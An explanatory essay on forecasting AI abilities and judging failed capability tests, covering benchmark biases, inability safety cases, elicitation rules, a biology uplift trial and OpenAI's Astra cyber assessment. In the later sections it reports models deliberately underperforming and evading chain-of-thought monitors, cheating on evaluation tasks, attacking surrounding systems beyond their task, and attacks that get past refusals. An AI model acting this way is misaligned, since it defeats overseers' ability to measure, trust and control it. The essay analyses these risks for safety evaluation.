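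These forecasters overestimated progress on only one of the five benchmarks, even though they were unusually optimistic about AI, with half expecting machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. They were also predicting only a year ahead, on tests where models already had some success, so they could extrapolate from earlier results. The 2021 forecasters had almost no earlier progress on MATH to extrapolate from.

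### Doubts that held and promises that came late

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Hinton had combined a forecast about reading images with advice about a profession. Radiologists also carry out procedures and discuss cases with other doctors, so a program could beat them on a set of images without being able to do their job.

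One of the four benchmarks in Steinhardt's contest measured whether image classifiers still work after someone makes small, deliberate changes to the pictures. The forecasters expected 70.4% accuracy by June 2022, but progress was somewhat slower. That same year, they underestimated progress in mathematics.

Recent evidence also supports doubts about whether AI can do independent research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Two cases can't establish a general limit, and the papers' authors may have favoured their own way of answering the question. Still, the agents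 could do the part of research that is easiest to test automatically, but failed where experts had to judge the quality of the work.

Benchmarks and practical use differ in the same way. By the end of 2025, a model had beaten the human baseline on RE-Bench, yet Epoch AI cautions that this doesn't mean AI can automate AI research. The benchmark's tasks have clear feedback and seldom require work on several things at once, whereas real projects can involve millions of lines of code. Epoch AI also quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who says models become more impressive as fast as the optimists predict but more useful only as fast as the sceptics predict.

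Revenue is evidence against Patel's view. The median participant in the AI Digest survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Customers evidently found more uses for the models than even these forecasters had expected. But revenue doesn't show which tasks the models did well, so it can't settle a claim about any particular ability.

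Outside AI, forecasters have overestimated technological progress. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The low forecasts for AI therefore don't come from a general tendency to underestimate new technology.

### Why refuted doubts are easier to remember

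A list of famous wrong predictions can't show how often doubts about AI turn out wrong, because people are more likely to remember the doubts that did. Suppose critics make 100 claims that AI won't do something within two years, and 40 turn out wrong. If people remember half of the wrong claims but only a tenth of the right ones, they remember 20 wrong claims and 6 right ones. About 77% of the remembered claims were wrong, compared with 40% of all the claims.

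Undated claims that AI can't do something add to the bias in which examples people remember, because such claims can only be proved wrong or stay open. Bold promises can be subject to the same bias, since Hinton's remark is famous largely because it failed. Contests that record every forecast in advance and report every result are much better evidence than memorable examples on either side.

Benchmarks are also a biased sample of the things AI can't do. Their creators need questions with answers that someone knows or a program can check, so nearly all the tasks are solvable. Creators prefer questions that current models fail, because a test models already pass is of little use. Developers then compare their models on the benchmark and work to raise the scores, so a score that starts near zero will usually rise. Nobody has an answer key for choosing a research question worth a year's work,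 so tasks like that rarely become benchmarks, and progress on them may be much slower.

A benchmark made of tasks that models failed can include tasks the models could do if tested differently, so scores can later rise without any gain in the models' ability. For example, many of the failures on BIG-Bench Hard disappeared with a better prompt.

Sometimes it is unclear whether a claim that AI can't do something has been refuted. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews predictions its author made that January, including one that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal. After reports of AI systems proving dozens of obscure theorems, the author decided that this prediction had failed, but on closer inspection found the case more ambiguous.

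### Old models and conclusions about "AI"

Many claims of inability come from academic papers, which often test models that are no longer the best available. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, measured how far behind these models were. They searched 112,303 records and found 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law, education and coding. To compare models, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. For each paper, they calculated

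gap = index of the best model available at the time of the test − index of the best model in the paper

The median gap was 10.45 points among the 12,668 papers for which it could be calculated, and the gap grew by about 4 points a year. By comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

The size of the gap depends on assumptions about test dates and model versions. Of the papers with available full text, 18.4% stated when the tests took place. For the others, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication, unless the model came out later. In the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who report the date may choose models more carefully, or the assumed dates may be too late for many of the other papers, which would make the gap look larger. The audit also counted most mentions of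 "ChatGPT" without a version as GPT-3.5. When Gringras and Salahshoor instead guessed the version from the date, the overall median fell to 9.01 points.

The gap is larger than any of these figures for someone who reads a paper a year after publication, because better models have come out since. The abstract often doesn't help, since Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general rather than the models tested. They used a language model to classify the abstracts and corrected for its errors using 231 papers that people had also classified, which gives a range of about 47% to 58%. Among full-text papers that tested reasoning models, only 21.2% stated whether reasoning was switched on.

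The papers' conclusions may still be right. Gringras and Salahshoor say that testing models behind the frontier doesn't make a conclusion false, and they did not rerun any of the experiments with newer models. They had predicted that papers with negative conclusions would test models further behind the best available, but their analysis did not confirm this. A forecaster can't dismiss a reported failure just because the model is old. The failure is still evidence about that model in that set-up, and the forecaster has to estimate how much a newer model or a better set-up would change the result.

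### From a claim to a probability

A forecaster should begin by restating the claim to specify the system, the set-up and the date. Steinhardt's contest shows why the set-up matters. The best score on MATH that counted for June 2023 was 69.6%. Soon afterwards, a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code reached 84.3%, but this would not have counted because the rules excluded calculators. Two people who disagreed about whether AI could solve 80% of MATH could therefore both have been right about the set-up they had in mind.

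"AI agents can't do original research" is too vague to forecast. Based on the kind of test that Kirgis and colleagues ran, a forecaster could instead ask whether, by 7 October 2027, an agent will answer an unpublished machine-learning research question well enough that the original authors accept the result. The agent would have to run on a publicly available model, with any scaffold, at most $5,000 of computing and no human help after receiving the question. The budget and the date are arbitrary, but they allow everyone to agree later on what happened.

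The answer depends on three things, which the forecaster can estimate separately:

| Estimate | Symbol | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| A present model can already do it with better elicitation | a | 15% |
| If none can, a model released within the year will | b | 40% |
| If some model can, someone will test it well enough to show it | t | 80% |

The probability of a demonstration within the year is then

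[a + (1 − a) × b] × t = (0.15 + 0.85 × 0.40) × 0.80 ≈ 39%

With these illustrative values, there is a 49% chance that some model will have the ability by the deadline and a 39% chance that someone will demonstrate it.

The estimate for present models should depend on how good the failed tests were. The 15% in the example comes from applying Bayes' rule to an initial 30% after a failure on a test that would reveal the ability 60% of the time if the model has it. If the testers used only one prompt, or cut the agent off while its score was still rising, the estimate should stay closer to 30%. A few partial successes, or a rising probability for the correct answer, would be reasons to raise the estimate.

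For new models, a trend is a good starting point. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters on average failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of many people's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but there was no evidence that even it beat the trend rule. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which favours simple rules, and a rule that predicts no change will miss every new ability.

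When all models so far score near zero, there is no trend to extend, but the forecaster can look at what happened on similar tasks. The commenter on Steinhardt's post cited LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release. But a forecaster who draws examples only from benchmarks will probably overestimate progress on tasks that are hard to grade, for the reasons given above. The estimate should also take into account that present models can't do the task even with better elicitation, since b matters only in that case.

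The chance of a good test depends on cost, access and motive. Olympiad problems appear every year and many companies want to announce a gold medal, so someone is almost certain to test for one. The research question needs experts willing to hold back unpublished work and judge the results. Forecasters can also misjudge developers' motives. Many participants in the AI Digest survey thought companies would avoid publishing high Cybench scores because they might attract scrutiny, which was one reason their forecast was 20 points too low.

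Using a single value for t is a simplification, because testers have the whole year to examine present models, but a new model may come out a month before the deadline. If the chance of a good test is 90% for a present model and 70% for a new one, the probability of a demonstration is 0.15 × 0.90 + 0.34 × 0.70, or about 37%. The calculation also assumes that nobody mistakes a spurious success for a real one, so the rules for accepting a demonstration should exclude leaked answers and hidden human help.

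Estimating t separately also helps after the deadline. If a year passes and nobody has demonstrated the ability, the probability that some model has it falls from 49% to about 16% under the original values. If the chance of a good test had been only 30%, that probability would fall only to about 40%, because the lack of a demonstration would mostly reflect a lack of testing.

### Two forecasts for one benchmark

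Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, made forecasts that separate the effect of elicitation from the effect of newer models. They used release dates to predict each model's Elo, a rating based on which of two answers users prefer, and then used Elo to predict its benchmark score:

Elo = c × (release date) + d

score = 1 / [1 + exp(−(k × Elo + m))]

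The method fits c, d, k and m to existing models. The second formula produces an S-shaped curve that levels off near 100%. On six older benchmarks, with data from 38 models, the method predicted the best models' scores from earlier data with a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 points when scores were predicted directly from release dates. Some of these trials covered only about two months, so they show little about longer forecasts.

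Pimpale and colleagues made two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues that human reviewers checked. The low-elicitation forecast used 17 models in one simple scaffold, with at most 50 messages per task. The high-elicitation forecast also included the best results from public leaderboards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, fixed about 33% of the issues in the simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one. A claim in early 2025 that this model could not fix half of the issues would have been true for the simple scaffold but not for the best public one.

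The table compares their forecasts for January 2026 with the best scores that Epoch AI reports for the end of 2025:

| Benchmark | Low elicitation | High elicitation | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast | 1.13 |

The high-elicitation forecast was 6 points too high on software repair and 16 points too low on security. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks, so it isn't fully comparable.

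A fairer check of the low-elicitation forecast needs a simple scaffold. The SWE-bench project runs every model in a minimal loop with only a command line. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score in this set-up, 76.8% (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*), 23 points above the forecast for January. This scaffold differs from the one Pimpale and colleagues used, but it offers fewer tools, so better tools are unlikely to explain the gap.

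Built-in reasoning probably explains much of it. Nearly all the leading models in the February test ran with reasoning set to high. Pimpale and colleagues fitted their curves mostly to models without reasoning training, and warned that reasoning models might exceed their forecasts. By then, post-training had built into the models some of what testers previously had to add with a scaffold. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best set-up had scored 29 points higher than a simple one. Now the best scores from each kind of set-up were only about 4 points apart.

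The forecast dates for reaching 90% show the same pattern. Pimpale and colleagues expected a score of 90% around March 2026 with high elicitation. Anthropic published the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview in April, and a commenter in the LessWrong thread *Claude Mythos system card preview* gives the model's score as 93.9%. The forecast for low elicitation was January 2028, but according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0% with the minimal scaffold by 1 September 2026, at least 16 months before the forecast date.

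The latest scores may overstate the models' ability to repair software. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now rates the benchmark as flawed, and an OpenAI audit in February 2026 found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Memorized solutions could account for part of the rise, though nobody knows how much.

A forecaster in early 2025 could also have done better by using Pimpale and colleagues' figures to estimate how likely a claim of inability was to hold. One such claim is that no model would fix 75% of the issues with a minimal scaffold by the end of February 2026. The low-elicitation forecast was 54%, more than two typical errors below 75%. If the errors follow a bell curve, a new model had only about a 1% chance of reaching 75%.

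But the forecaster also knew that reasoning models had begun to appear. Suppose they gave a 30% chance that these models would do as well in a simple scaffold as the high-elicitation forecast predicted for the best one. That forecast was 87%, which puts the chance of reaching 75% at about 90%. The combined estimate for new models is then

0.70 × 0.01 + 0.30 × 0.90 ≈ 28%

The 30% is easier to choose in hindsight, but even a 10% chance would have raised the estimate from 1% to about 10%. Typical errors in past data come from periods when the methods of building models stayed roughly the same, so a forecaster has to allow separately for a change in method.

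## Negative test results in safety decisions

If an ability is given a 2% chance of appearing, a forecaster can wait to see whether it does, but a developer deciding whether to release the model can't, because the release itself may cause the harm.

Suppose a model with a dangerous ability, released without safeguards, would do on average 200 times as much damage as the safeguards cost, and the safeguards would prevent all of it. The developer should then omit the safeguards only if the probability that the model has the ability is below 1 in 200, or 0.5%. If that probability is 30% before testing, failing a test that detects the ability in 95% of models that have it lowers the probability only to about 2%. To lower it to 0.5%, the test would have to detect the ability in about 99% of such models. A failed test can therefore be strong enough evidence to forecast that a model lacks the ability,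 but too weak to justify releasing it without safeguards.

### From a failed test to a release

Developers can set out their reasons for a release in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The paper traces the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The simplest kind is an inability argument, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines as a claim that a system isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries to. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) noted that developers at the time relied largely on such arguments, whether or not they spelled them out.

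An inability argument has four steps. In the example below, a developer wants to know whether a coding agent could plant backdoors, which are hidden ways into a program, in the company's own software:

| Step | Example | Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a measure of risk | Backdoors the agent could plant in a month | The measure covers the harm that matters | The agent does damage in another way, such as leaking passwords |
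| Build a proxy task | Plant a backdoor in a practice project without alerting a monitor | An agent that could do it in real projects could do it here | Real projects offer openings that the practice project lacks |
| Elicit | Testers try to make the agent succeed in 200 runs | The testers get at least as much out of the model as real use would | The testers miss a good method, or the model underperforms |
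| Extrapolate | Turn the result into a limit on backdoors per month | Conditions stay like those of the test | Someone builds a better scaffold after the release |

Even if an agent fails every test run, the upper limit on its success rate may not be low enough to be reassuring. For 200 failed runs, the rule of three gives a limit of about 1.5%. An agent that handles 1,000 pieces of work a month and tries to plant a backdoor in each could therefore succeed up to about 15 times a month.

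### What people could extract, and what the model might do unprompted

The third step can support a limit on what human users could get a model to do or a limit on what the model might do without being asked, and these two limits need different evidence.

For human users, the developer has to compare the testers with the likely attackers. A hundred full-time testers are probably more skilled than any lone criminal. Attackers may learn better methods after the release, but testers can read the same publications and repeat the tests. If a repeated test reveals a danger, the developer can restrict a model kept on its own servers, but nobody can recall one that others have downloaded.

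Barnett and Thiergart (2024) accept in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests could rule out misuse in principle, if testers are better than attackers at finding dangerous uses. Testers can have advantages that attackers lack, such as access to fine-tuning or to a version of the model without safety training. But attackers who stole the model's parameters would gain the same advantages, and a government's hackers may have more expertise than the testers.

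Comparing people doesn't help with what a model might do unprompted, because the model could use an ability that no tester brought out. Fine-tuning can remove deliberate underperformance only if the model also underperforms on the training tasks. Suppose testers train a model on five of ten dangerous tasks and test it on the other five, and the model underperforms only on secretly cooperating with other copies of itself. If that task is in the test half, the training may never correct the behaviour, just as training on other tasks did not unlock Oak in the auditing game. Testers also can't write demonstrations of a strategy that no person has thought of.

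Evaluators sometimes read a model's chain of thought for signs that it is holding back, but this evidence has become weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, when instructed to evade monitoring, could underperform on tests without the monitors noticing. Innocent-looking reasoning therefore doesn't guarantee that a model is making a full effort, although the finding doesn't show that Astra holds back on its own initiative.

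### A template for hacking

Goemans and colleagues give a detailed inability argument for cyberattacks. They begin with a risk model, which names an attacker, a method and a target. In their main example, a technically skilled person with no security training uses the AI system to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the system cannot raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next type of attacker on the paper's scale.

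The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. One set tests finding flaws and another tests exploiting them. The developer measures how apprentices score on both sets without help, then checks that the AI system scores lower. Goemans and colleagues want both automated runs and experiments with people, because a skilled attacker could build an agent that does better than a person chatting with the model.

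One recommendation is that developers test at least the easiest harmful uses, because a system that fails at these is unlikely to manage harder ones. This assumes that tasks have roughly the same order of difficulty for models as for people, which isn't always true. For example, GPT-3 wrote correct code for reversing a list but couldn't reverse one itself.

The template also lists "defeaters", ways the argument could fail. Commercial pressure might lead testers to choose tasks the model performs badly on. Governments keep some methods of attack secret, so the list of risk models may have gaps. Testers can't write tests for attacks nobody has imagined, so for these the template relies on monitoring after release and a plan for taking the system offline. Developers would have strong financial reasons not to carry out that plan.

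Each claim in the template is either true or false, but Goemans and colleagues suggest that later versions could give each claim a probability. If an argument needed five independent claims and each had a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only 77%. In the other 23% of cases, at least one claim would be false and the argument would fail, though the model might still be harmless.

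### Rules for testers

Several organisations have tried to standardise elicitation. Under METR's guidelines, as cited by Goemans and colleagues, testers should keep improving prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning on a separate set of practice tasks until no spurious failures remain and further work brings little gain.

Testers can then sort the failures on the real test by cause. If the software cut off the instructions, or the model refused on ethical grounds, testers can fix the problem and rerun the task, or count the task as a success. If the model misunderstood a difficult technical idea, the failure still counts, because correcting the misunderstanding would give the model part of the answer.

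Testers also need a safety margin for improvements that other people may find later. For instance, if apprentices solve 40% of the exercises, a developer might require safeguards once the model reaches 25%. It is hard to know how large the margin should be. Barnett and Thiergart cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited a common type of software flaw in 5% of cases. With a new scaffold, the same model succeeded in 71% of cases with one attempt each and 100% with several, so a 15-point margin would have been far too small.

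The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarises a checklist for researchers, which includes setting a baseline, choosing the type of analysis, running a pilot study, keeping test material out of the training data, and reporting failed methods so that colleagues don't repeat them. The institute also uses elicitation to model different attackers, since a novice may lack the skill to build a scaffold or the money to run one.

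The European Union has included similar duties in a Code of Practice for developers of the most advanced models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises both under-elicitation and deception by the model. The elicitation must match what potential attackers could do and how the developer expects people to use the model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models.

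The code is voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission was due to start enforcing for these models on 2 August 2026. The code's preamble, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, allows less advanced methods if they can "conclusively" rule out a risk. If "conclusively" means with certainty, a failed test can't rule one out. But the preamble also says that scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk, which gives developers and regulators room to accept strong evidence short of proof.

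### A safety judgement built on trends and assurances

METR's November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how much besides test scores can go into a judgement of low risk. METR assessed the risk that, within six months, OpenAI's models could become capable of speeding up AI research more than tenfold or of obtaining and defending the resources to run independently of people.

The model's time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. To check whether the test had been unfair, METR removed seven faulty tasks and counted cheating as success. This raised the estimate to about 5 hours 15 minutes, which METR still considered far from dangerous. Extending the past trend at a fast but plausible rate gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR set its limit at 20 hours and judged that even a time horizon that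 long would be too short for either danger.

METR also relied on statements from OpenAI without verifying them. OpenAI said that it had not suppressed relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide its reasoning, and that it had shared any elicitation methods known to improve performance drastically. An outside tester can't answer these questions alone, but the assurances come from a company that wants to release the model. METR adds that OpenAI had to approve the report and could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information, although METR changed none of its conclusions because of the review.

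The forecast has been only roughly accurate. In June 2026, two months after the forecast period ended, METR's usual scoring put GPT-5.6 Sol below the 20-hour limit. But the confidence interval extended well past that limit, and so did the estimates that didn't count cheating as failure.

METR treats such scores as a rough upper limit on practical ability, because agents have usually done worse in messy real settings than on its tests. But Barnett and Thiergart warn that models may perform much better in real use than in a controlled test. Who is right may depend on the task and the user, so evaluators need experiments in which people use the models for real work.

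### 153 novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest such experiment in biology, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biological requests.

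The core sequence consisted of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells. Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed it. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to succeed. They calculate that with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

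The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence against a doubling. If a useless model would produce a significant result 5% of the time, someone who gave a doubling a 30% chance beforehand would still give it about 22% after the non-significant result. The actual numbers are somewhat stronger evidence against a doubling, because the group with language models did slightly worse.

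Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that language models make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with language models also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. They did best at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group.

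If the assumptions of that analysis hold, the trial makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models raised novices' success on an average task of this kind more than about 2.6-fold. This is useful because some fears about these models involved much larger effects, but it does not rule out a doubling or show that the models made no difference. For the core sequence, the same analysis gives a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If 66 of 1,000 similar novices would succeed with the internet alone, about 87 would succeed with a language model, though the number could plausibly be from 46 to 155.

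The result is also weak evidence about other users or later models. Four in ten participants with language models never uploaded an image for the model to examine, and all had only four hours of training in using such models. Experts might ask better questions and notice wrong answers. Hong and colleagues warn against using their estimate as a worst case for the most advanced models, or for models with better tools. But they also divided the work into separate tasks and supplied the laboratory and materials, which made finishing the sequence easier than carrying out a whole project alone.

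### When a developer can't rule an ability out

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the threshold for its strictest safeguards. A model reaches that level if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

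Before it had proof, OpenAI expanded safety testing and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the positive evidence the company had by 1 September. Astra scored 100% on a test of building attacks from known flaws. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI made a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. During that test, Astra discovered and used two other flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level.

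OpenAI could no longer argue that Astra lacked the ability, so its case for release depended on safeguards. But the claim that attackers can't get past the safeguards is also a claim of inability, and testing it raises the same problems. In a test that tried to trick Astra into helping with cyberattacks, it refused 91.5% of requests. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has further layers of protection, but the refusal rate alone doesn't establish that a persistent attacker would fail.

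OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack surrounding systems instead of solving the task it was given. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra in none. This is a large improvement, but even 100 runs without an attempt would be compatible with a true rate of up to 3%.

### How much doubt should count

Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can't set upper limits on a model's abilities, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited everything the model can do. They add that developers can't count on milder abilities appearing first as a warning, since a dangerous ability might appear at the same time. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), they call for AI development to halt if tests reveal unacceptable dangers or if developers can't adequately justify the assumptions behind the tests.

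A failed test can't establish a guaranteed limit on a model's abilities, but it can be evidence of one, and the strength of that evidence depends on the test. If several skilled teams with full access search for a familiar hacking skill and find nothing, that can be strong evidence that amateurs won't find it either. The objection that a failed test is not, on its own, strong evidence of a missing ability is much stronger for what a model might do unprompted, because nobody knows how likely the tests are to reveal a hidden ability of that kind.

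Under a rule that presumes every ability present until disproved, every model would count as dangerous, because no test can disprove an ability with certainty. A threshold such as OpenAI's Critical level would then no longer separate Astra from far weaker models. Caution also has drawbacks. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and expects its safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including that of people who defend computer systems. If these defenders find flaws later as a result, attackers have longer to use them.

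A developer can avoid both extremes by deciding in advance how much doubt is acceptable, given the possible harm and the cost of safeguards. If the expected damage were 20 times the cost of the safeguards, the developer could do without them at any probability below 5%, so the 2% probability that remains after a model fails a good test would be low enough. Goemans and colleagues prefer thresholds in words because they think nobody can yet evaluate numerical ones reliably, but even a rough range would make the standard clearer. In its August announcement, OpenAI defined the Critical level but did not say how unlikely that level would have to be before the company considered it ruled out. Publishing that figure before the tests would let outsiders check whether OpenAI applies the same standard to a model it is eager to release.
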